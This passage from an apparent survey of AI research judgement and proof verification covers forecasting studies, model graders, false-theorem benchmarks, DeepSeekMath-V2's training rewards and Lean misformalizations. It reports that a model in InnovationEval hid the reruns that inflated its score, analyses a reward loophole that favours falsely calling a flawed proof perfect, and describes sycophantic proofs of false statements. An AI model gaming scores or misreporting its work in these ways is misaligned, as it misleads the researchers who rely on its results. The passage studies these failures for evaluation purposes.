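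Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own answers to the same questions. Human reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. But most such disagreements are probably about borderline papers, and scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline. A rerun of the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in much the same way.

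In that rerun, Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, whereas in InnovationEval it did not report the reruns that had inflated its score. This suggests that the task matters as much as the model. An agent has more reason to be cautious when it must satisfy a critical reviewer than when it must beat a score, which it might do by repeating runs until one scores well by chance. This is only a guess, because the setups differed in other ways.

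### Predicting which ideas will work

Models seem to do much better when the question is narrower. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) treated taste as a forecasting problem. They collected pairs of methods compared in the same AI paper, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training. A model read descriptions of both methods, without the results, and predicted which one did better on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1.

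GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time with a tool that found and summarised relevant older papers. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77%.

The paper describes the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may be slightly unfair. The researchers asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random, independently each time, would score only 25%. A score of 51.9% could therefore reflect some real skill, partly hidden by sensitivity to the order of the ideas. GPT-4.1 without the older papers scored 42% on a sample of 600 pairs, and order sensitivity is the easiest explanation for a score below 50%.

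For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs in their own areas, with five people on each topic. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with older papers | 29 | 64.4% |

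The model judged seven more pairs correctly than the expert majority did. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. Together, the experts did no better than chance, even though most of them had published on the topic they judged.

A model could do well on this test by learning a shortcut, such as always choosing the more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest possible shortcuts and checked 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut would have picked the winner and 68.5% when it would have picked the loser. The system may rely somewhat on such features, but it clearly doesn't depend on any one of them.

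The system also gives no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. A researcher can use the 77% version to decide which experiment to run first, but can't learn from it why an idea is weak or notice when its reasons don't apply.

For the harder test, Wen and colleagues used 35 unpublished ideas, about half from a language model and half from experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Comparing these ideas with existing baselines gave 33 usable pairs, and the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

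A successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at such forecasts. Its data came from public leaderboards in language processing. It did not show how much these forecasts help a researcher or an AI system choose among new ideas.

Predicting which ideas will work matters less when each one can be tested quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in a model, such as deception. Each trial took about half an hour on a single chip, and the agents could keep trying to raise benchmark scores. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop their own methods, which did worse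 than the agents' best. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used, so their gains were not just the lucky scores that the InnovationEval models sought. At half an hour per trial, an agent can test many bad ideas, which it could not do at 103 hours per idea.

### How ratings change after the experiment

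The cost of experiments is the reason people rate ideas before anyone carries them out. Si and colleagues, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested how well such ratings hold up. They recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out ideas assigned at random, some written by experts and others by a language model. They then compared the reviewers' scores for the ideas with the scores for the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives these changes, on a ten-point scale:

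| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.00 on average, against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. Afterwards, the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. The second difference was not statistically significant, but scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four ratings.

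Human experts were misled here, so the result is as much a warning about expert judgement as about the model's ideas. Reviewers have to guess whether a proposal will work, but they can look at the results of a finished project.

The way the model's ideas were chosen may also have contributed. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ran a tournament to pick the most promising. Choosing a few winners from thousands by how good they look favours ideas that look better than they are. The experts had no such pool to choose from, so we would expect a steeper fall for the model's ideas even if its typical idea were as good as an expert's. The gap matters just as much in practice, because anyone using AI to generate ideas in bulk will need to filter them. But the selection effect suggests that the filter should learn from what happened when people tried similar ideas, as Wen and colleagues'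 system does, and not from how impressive a proposal sounds.

### Correct but hard to read

In September 2026 Levent Alpöge and a collaborator at New York University released proofs that solutions to three systems of equations for fluid flow, including the three-dimensional Euler equations, can blow up even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. A solution blows up when some quantity grows without limit in finite time. They worked with several language models, and Lean verified the results.

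The collaborator nevertheless apologised for the papers. The collaborator said the first proof a model produced was "the most horrendous" they had ever read, and that the published account of the Euler result "can only be described as AI slop". The two had wanted to spend weeks making the argument readable but released it early, under what the collaborator described as outside pressure.

A kernel accepts a valid proof even if no one can follow it. Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn which idea made the proof work and where else it might apply, and a bad write-up hides both. It can also hide whose idea it was. The collaborator credited the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years, and a Lean certificate would not show that.

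Models may be better at noticing bad exposition than at avoiding it. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents first submitted papers so hard to read that the researchers asked for a rewrite. David Africa, one of the original authors, still found the rewritten personas paper "dense and heavily hedged". The agent's own reviewer had complained about "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers", which was a fair description of the problem, but the agent did not solve it.

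### One ability or several

Calling all of this "taste" suggests a single talent that a model either has or lacks. AI research alone involves more than 60 distinct tasks, according to a taxonomy by Joe Kwon and two Epoch researchers that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described in June. The studies here cover only a few of them, and each has its own definition of success:

| Study | What the model does | What counts as success |
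|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Carries out an employee's task | Meeting the standard for an employee |
| Owen and Bye | Invents a training method | Matching the gain from a human invention |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answers an open research question | Persuading an expert who has studied the same question |
| Wen and colleagues | Chooses between two described methods | Picking the one that won on more benchmarks |
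| Si and colleagues | Proposes an idea | Good ratings before and after someone tries it |

Only the experiment by Wen and colleagues tests a model's verdict directly. In the others, the model has to produce something, so the results depend on its other abilities as well as its judgement.

Some evidence suggests that these abilities are separate. Training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of past experiments made it much better at forecasting, but training it to reason about them did not. Kirgis and colleagues found that an AI reviewer could name a paper's main faults, but the agent that received the review failed to act on them. Models also seem to find technical faults more easily than they recognise originality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviewers focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert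 reviewers did.

However, several of the failures could have the same cause, a poor sense of how good work needs to be. Such a model would stop at its first attempt, leave half its budget unused and give a hopeless paper a "Weak Reject". Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had fixated on an early interpretation.

A direct test would give many models all these tasks and check whether those that do well on one also do well on the others. Until somebody runs it, it is safer to assume that the abilities are separate. For example, a model that correctly predicts benchmark winners 77% of the time may still be unable to tell whether a benchmark is worthwhile. A judge therefore needs testing on the exact judgment it will have to make.

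## Whether models can tell a sound written proof from a flawed one

If nobody has translated a written proof into Lean, a reader has to judge whether it is correct, and that reader is now often a model. Unlike a judgment of research taste, a verdict on a proof is either right or wrong, so researchers can measure how often models make mistakes.

### How graders mark a proof

The usual scale for grading proofs comes from mathematics olympiads, where each solution gets a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Markers use a reference solution, which is a proof known to be correct, and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each part. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests model graders in a "full" setting, where they get both of these, and a "blind" setting, where they get only the problem and the candidate proof, like the referee of a new theorem.

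Researchers then compare the model's marks with those of experts. The share of proofs on which the two agree is easy to understand, but it can make a bad grader look good. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 marked olympiad proofs. About a third of these proofs deserve a pass (6 or 7 points), so a grader that failed everything would agree with the experts 66% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A weighted version penalises large differences in marks more than small ones.

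The two error rates that matter most in practice are the false acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed proofs that the grader passes, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound proofs that it fails.

Experts also disagree with each other, so a small difference between a model's mark and an expert's does not always mean the model's mark is wrong. Two experts marked the 48 solutions that Ospanov and colleagues used. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and marks within one point of each other to 85%, for a weighted kappa of 0.76. In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, kappa was 0.57 for one pair of experts and about 0.5 between the model judge and each of three experts. One expert in *QEDBENCH* (2026) commented "The solution is wrong" on a proof and still gave it 0.75 out of 1.

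### Competition proofs

The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that researchers gave leading models the problems from the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) hours after the contest and had experts mark the proofs. In the results, published as *Proof or Bluff?*, the best model scored just under 5%. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a testing platform based at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT.

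Marking by hand could not keep up with this progress. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them judged proofs as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as well as GPT-5. DeepMind also built an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, whose scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.93 to 0.96. But a grader can correlate perfectly with experts and still pass proofs they fail, for example if it adds one point to every mark. When Ospanov and colleagues used ProofAutoGrader's prompt with four other models to mark individual proofs, weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, even with a majority vote over 16 attempts.

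Grading seems to be much easier with a correct proof to compare against. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had models grade 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench with the reference solutions in hand. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap open model, agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time at about a hundred times the price. Grayzel then had three cheap models grade all 1,000 proofs. Experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

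MathArena used three models as a jury for the USAMO 2026 and then had people review every mark:

| Author of the proofs | Score after human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks | Claude Opus 4.6's marks | GPT-5.4's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

Gemini overrated its own proofs by 11 points and Claude's by 19. General leniency explains this better than self-preference does, since a lenient grader has more undeserved points to give when the proofs are worse. GPT-5.4's marks were almost exactly right. However, the contest has only six problems, and people reviewing an existing mark may be biased towards it.

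### What an acceptance is worth

University mathematics is harder to grade. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the proofs, and 11 models then judged them without a reference solution. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, accepted 78.9% of the sound proofs and 26.7% of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the sound proofs and 62.1% of the flawed ones.

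Someone who relies on a grader needs a different number, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. It is

q · f / (q · f + (1 − q) · t)

where q is the share of submitted proofs that are wrong, f is the false acceptance rate and t is the share of sound proofs that the grader accepts. Suppose GPT-5.5 judges 1,000 proofs, half of them wrong. It accepts about 134 of the 500 wrong proofs and 395 of the 500 sound ones, so 25% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Here is the result for other values of q:

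| Submitted proofs that are wrong | Wrong among those GPT-5.5 accepts | Wrong among those Claude Opus 4.8 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | 25% | 39% |
| 90% | 75% | 85% |

So the same grader can be quite useful for checking a careful author's drafts but nearly useless for picking a correct proof from a hundred attempts at an open problem. These error rates probably overstate how often graders misjudge ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues left out proofs that were easy to judge. But errors in research are often subtle too, such as the one wrong sign that led to the withdrawal of some OpenAI papers.

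Evidence on research-level proofs is more limited but points the same way. In *LemmaBench* (2026), models tried to prove lemmas from recent papers, and experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted. The experts confirmed 67% to 83% of these proofs, depending on which model wrote them.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 200 open conjectures from recent papers and had GPT models try to settle them. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A fresh instance of the same model reviewed each solution and passed 84% of them. No expert checked the solutions, and Jenne and colleagues do not present them as established results. A reviewer as lenient as Claude Opus 4.8 was in the experiment by Kong and colleagues would pass 84% of the solutions if only 64% were right. The actual reviewers may have been much better than that,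 but we can't tell from the pass rate alone.

Kong and colleagues also checked the reasons that models gave. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis. When a model rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason, the proof's author may repair a step that was fine and leave the real error in place.

Better provers were usually better at rejecting flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78 across the 11 models), but they also tended to reject more sound ones. Overall skill at judging had little connection with skill at proving. When GPT-5.5 rejected a sound proof, it was almost always because it treated a harmless omission or unusual notation as a serious fault. It also missed kinds of error that it rarely made itself, such as gaps in an argument's structure.

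### Asking for a proof of a false theorem

Another way to test a model's judgement is to ask it to prove something false. For example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4 is false, since 2 + 4 = 6, but a beginner might appear to prove it by writing both numbers as 2k and adding them to get 4k. A model with sound judgement would notice the problem instead of supplying the requested proof, as a sycophantic model would.

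Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, had a model turn theorems from 2025 competitions into false ones and had experts review the changes. GPT-5 did best but still accepted the false theorem 29% of the time. Extra instructions and additional training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv also asks models to prove false statements. It has 87, made by altering statements from the abstracts of research papers, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it has no proof. Marking is easy, because the judge only has to check whether the model claims a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the USAMO, so evidently a model can write correct proofs of true theorems and still fail to notice that a statement is false.

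The test asks for a proof, which implies that the statement is true. A model might do better if asked "is this true?" instead. A model that never claimed a proof would get a perfect score, so a high score is informative only if the model also proves true theorems. These results date from May 2026, and models released since then may do better.

### Training a model to judge its own proofs

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained to write proofs and to find the faults in them without a reference solution. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that they first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's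 faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

This reward ignores the list of faults, so a verifier could be rewarded for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if it had made up the fault. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a second verifier, which judges whether the faults exist and justify the first verifier's score. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's mark. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the second verifier, whose marks the first had been trained to raise, so part of the gain may not be real.

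The next step was to train the proof writer. Before this training, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by a criticism and a score of its own work. If the answer was in the right format, the reward was

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the mark for its self-criticism. With m = 1, the formula gives these rewards:

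| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A model that cannot solve a problem gets 0.24 if it reports that its proof is wrong and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. It does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers. The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which rewards agreement with the verifier's score, s, even when s is wrong. If the verifier misses an error in a proof, a model that honestly reports the error gets 0.76, while a model that calls the proof perfect gets 1.

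In the last two rounds of training, the system also produced its own labels. It criticised each proof many times, checked whether the criticisms were valid, and labelled the proof correct if it confirmed no faults. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Still, if every check missed an error, the flawed proof would have entered the training data labelled as correct, and the next verifier would have learned to accept the error.

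The trained model could improve its proofs by revising them. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its proofs got better as it was allowed more attempts, from one up to eight. When it made 32 separate attempts at a problem, the proof it rated highest was clearly better than the average. The system's own verifier scored these proofs, so the contest results, which experts graded, are stronger evidence. In the contests, the model kept a pool of proofs, criticised each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

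The best independent evidence comes from MathArena, which entered another DeepSeek model in the 2025 Putnam using the same procedure. The official jury gave the model 86%, enough to rank among the top three human participants. The problems were new, so it could not have memorised the solutions.

### When revision helps

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six earlier models, including GPT-4, repeatedly criticise and rewrite their answers in translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning. The answers became more fluent, but the models increasingly overrated them. Larger models and models that received accurate outside feedback had less of this bias.

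For example, suppose a model revises the beginner's argument about even numbers without noticing that k appears twice. It will improve the wording and perhaps explain why 4k is even, but the proof will still be wrong. The model will be more confident in the proof because it has fixed every fault it could see.

Checking the same proof several times helps modestly. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier and tested it on 94 proofs. With a single check, it accepted 23% of the flawed ones. When a proof had to pass eight separate checks, this fell to 15%, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. If the eight checks had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have passed them all, so the verifier evidently makes mostly the same mistakes each time.

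More rounds of revision do not always help either. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in correct solutions so that each would deserve a particular mark, then criticise and adjust the result. Experts' marks matched the intended ones best with a limit of five rounds (weighted kappa 0.88), compared with 0.68 for seven and 0.74 for nine. Raising the limit above five showed no benefit, though the decline may be due to chance because each setting had only ten proofs.

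Revision is more likely to help when the verdict contains information that the proof's author lacked, which can come from a reference proof or another model. The automatic grader in *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test on theoretical computer science, is given the reference proof and accepts a candidate only if at least three of four verdicts are favourable. In June 2026 the organisers of First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, compared four AI systems. The best system solved six or seven problems out of ten, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. That system was built around a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" including Claude and Gemini when it was stuck.

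Lean can also help tell sound written proofs from flawed ones, though with a different kind of error. *LeanSide* (2026) translates a user's written proof into Lean and reports the result in ordinary language. Among 137 proofs, it approved very few bad ones, but it marked 11 of the 56 correct ones as containing an error. That balance is much better than a lenient model judge's for someone who wants to avoid publishing a false theorem. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean to produce training data for graders. A model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, and the prose steps are labelled according to whether the Lean steps work.

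### Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function

In August 2026 Anthropic described a case in which a model checked its own research. The research concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. These zeros carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie on the line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

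Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. It doubted that it could make meaningful progress, and Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". In a second attempt lasting a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents that tested ideas numerically against known zeros and reviewed each other's work.

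Once it had the new bound, Claude had subagents review the proof, search numerically for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found it. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist examine the work. These checks are much stronger than rereading a draft, because numerical tests can reveal an error even when the model believes the proof, and a fresh proof is less likely to repeat a mistake than a review of the old one. But all the subagents were copies of Claude and could have shared a misunderstanding. Anthropic also reported a single success, so we can't tell from this case how often the same process would approve a false result.

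Human review and formal proof therefore still mattered. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, validated the argument and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude and Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, also produced a Lean version that passed comparator, the checking tool that Lean's manual recommends. Claude later revised the paper to clarify the proof and add historical context.

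Claude's doubts had been too strong in this case, though it did not solve the problem it was given. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from the techniques to such a proof. Alpöge has since found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude, in November, which made the 67.2% bound obsolete.

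## Formal statements that say something other than the informal ones

Lean checks the argument in a formal proof, so no model or referee has to, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one. A formal statement that doesn't is called a misformalization, and it compiles like any other statement.

A formal statement can be proved and still not mean what its author intended. If the statement is stronger than intended, it may be false, and then it has no proof. A weaker statement is usually easier to prove, and its proof looks normal. If the hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is vacuous, and anyone who notices the contradiction can prove it in a few lines.

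### Zero, subtraction and division

The version of Fermat's Last Theorem on the Xena blog claims too much:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean's ℕ includes 0. Excluding the case where a, b and c are all 0 would not be enough, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement has to require that a and b are both positive. Nobody can prove it as it stands, but a disproof would hide the mistake. An AI system could "refute Fermat's Last Theorem" by setting a, b and c to 0, and the kernel would accept the disproof.

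Wrongly including 0 in an assumption can make a theorem vacuous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMATH, a set of 5,560 Lean problems. The problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version assumes this for n = 0 as well. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum is 0, but the assumption requires it to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies that, so the theorem is vacuous. Including 0 can also make an existence claim trivial. For example, if 0 is allowed, a = b = c = 0 is a solution to a³ + b³ = c³ in the natural numbers.

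Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib fills in values that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Dividing a real number by 0 gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Another FormalMATH problem compares two sets:

```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
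```

In ordinary arithmetic, the upper set is 2, 5, 10 and so on, and the lower set has those numbers and also 1, so the upper set is contained in the lower one. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so the lower set starts at 5 and lacks both 1 and 2. This makes the statement false and the reverse inclusion true.

Division of natural numbers drops the remainder. A problem that asks for the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 has the answer 5, but in Lean's natural numbers 1/2 is 0 and n/9 stays 0 until n reaches 9. A statement that the answer is 5 is unprovable. Division by zero can also make a false claim provable:

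```
∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
```

No real number has this property in ordinary mathematics, but x = 0 has it in Lean. The kernel would accept the proof, and only a reader who noticed the strange choice of x would see the problem.

### Hypotheses, conclusions and quantifiers

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem cover more cases, sometimes too many. A 1991 olympiad problem joins every two of 997 points in a plane, colours the midpoints red and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, began like this:

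```
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991
```

The formal statement doesn't require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false. The corrected version adds the hypothesis `Function.Injective points`.

A missing hypothesis can also be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of an exercise on linear maps in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The condition is unnecessary, although they call it essential. The proof uses only a complement to a subspace, and every subspace has one, even in infinite dimensions. The Lean theorem is true and more general than the exercise, so a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

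If a theorem claims that something exists, leaving out a condition on that thing makes the theorem easier. Another ProofNet exercise concerns a group with 312 elements. It asks for a proof that, for some prime p dividing 312, the group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (roughly, a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p, sitting symmetrically inside the group). Slightly shortened, the Lean version was:

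```
theorem exercise_4_5_14 (hG : card G = 312) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

The formal statement doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so taking p = 1 and the subgroup with one element proves it. That proof doesn't show anything about the original exercise.

An extra hypothesis also makes a theorem weaker. Adding `(h : m = n)` to the theorem about the sum of two even numbers would reduce it to the special case that the beginner's faulty argument covers. Dropping part of the conclusion has the same effect. A 1983 olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but several Lean versions contain only the inequality. A 1981 problem requires the value of f(4, 1981), but one Lean version requires only a rule relating each value to the next. Xena found that the code for about 38 of OpenAI's papers didn't state the main theorem at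 all.

The order of quantifiers matters too:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, n < m
∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n < m
```

The upper line is true, because m = n + 1 always works. The lower line is false, because it requires a single m larger than every natural number. A proof would rule out the mistake of moving "there exists" to the front, which makes a claim stronger, but not the mistake of moving it later, which makes a claim weaker.

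*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a subtle mismatch in a collection of 7,559 Lean statements hosted by Google DeepMind. Paul Erdős asked whether graphs with a certain property exist. The Lean version fixed the set of vertices in advance, which changed the question to whether every set of vertices supports such a graph. A set with one vertex is too small, so a solver could have answered "no" without addressing Erdős's question.

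### Empty theorems and misleading definitions

A problem from the 2011 olympiad shortlist concerns an infinite word whose shortest repeating block has length N. An early version in CombiBench expressed this with two hypotheses:

```
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The lower line is meant to exclude any shorter period, but it also covers N' = 0. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so every word has period 0 and no word satisfies `hW'`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a short proof that derives a contradiction from this without addressing the problem's question. The same few lines would also prove the opposite conclusion. Requiring N' to be positive fixes the statement.

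A definition may also mean something other than its name suggests. *Formal Conjectures* once contained this one:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. So no polynomial has "odd coefficients" if every coefficient must be odd. A theorem about all such polynomials would be vacuously true, and a theorem that one exists would be false. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the error immediately. The project now encourages contributors to add tests like this, and 2,144 of its statements are tests.

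A formal statement can also differ from the informal one if its author applies a reviewed definition in the wrong setting. Another Erdős problem concerns dividing a group into non-overlapping pieces that together cover it. The Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition` on subgroups, where the pieces must generate the whole group but need not cover it.

Contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection by November 2026. In 140 of them, the translator had misrepresented the text, for instance with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats types and operations, and nine from syntax errors such as a misplaced bracket. The other 39 came from the written problem itself. Some sources left a convention unstated, such as "for sufficiently large N", and others contained copying mistakes, so even a word-for-word translation would formalize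 the wrong problem.

### Three audits of benchmarks

Researchers test AI provers on sets of Lean statements, so errors in those statements distort the scores. One of the best-known sets, miniF2F, has 488 problems, mostly from competitions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) required AI systems to start from the written problem, as a contestant does, then translate it into Lean and prove it. A proof counted only if it solved the original problem.

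Earlier papers had reported 97% accuracy for translation and 69% for proving. If both figures were right and the errors were independent, about 67% of problems should be both translated correctly and proved. The best result with those systems was about 36%. Part of the gap came from the translation figure, which was based on a language model's judgments. Lean experts who checked the same system's translations accepted only 66%. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experts looked at the first translation that compiled, while the model judge seems to have had up to 128 attempts in which to find one it accepted.

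The other cause was errors in the benchmark. Ospanov and colleagues compared every formal statement with its written problem by hand, found discrepancies in more than half the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, and they classed 81 as excessively simplified. Goedel-V2, the strongest prover they tested, solved 73 of those 81 before the repairs and 55 after. It also solved nine of the 16 previously unprovable problems, but its overall score on the test half of the benchmark still fell from 82% to 74%.

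The full pipeline, however, improved from 49% to 70% on the test half when Goedel-V2 was paired with the better of two translators. The written problems had also been faulty, and under contest rules a proof of an oversimplified problem had earned no credit.

In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) also inspected the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet by hand and found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries (31.8%). These versions had been converted almost directly from an older version of Lean. Errors in ProofNet affect tests of translation as well as proving, because some automatic metrics compare a new translation with the benchmark's own, so a correct translation fails when it differs from a faulty reference.

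Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search formal statements for suspicious patterns, and ran them on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. For example, when a program finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a, and reports a possible error if it fails. Other programs look for small numbers that refute the statement, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

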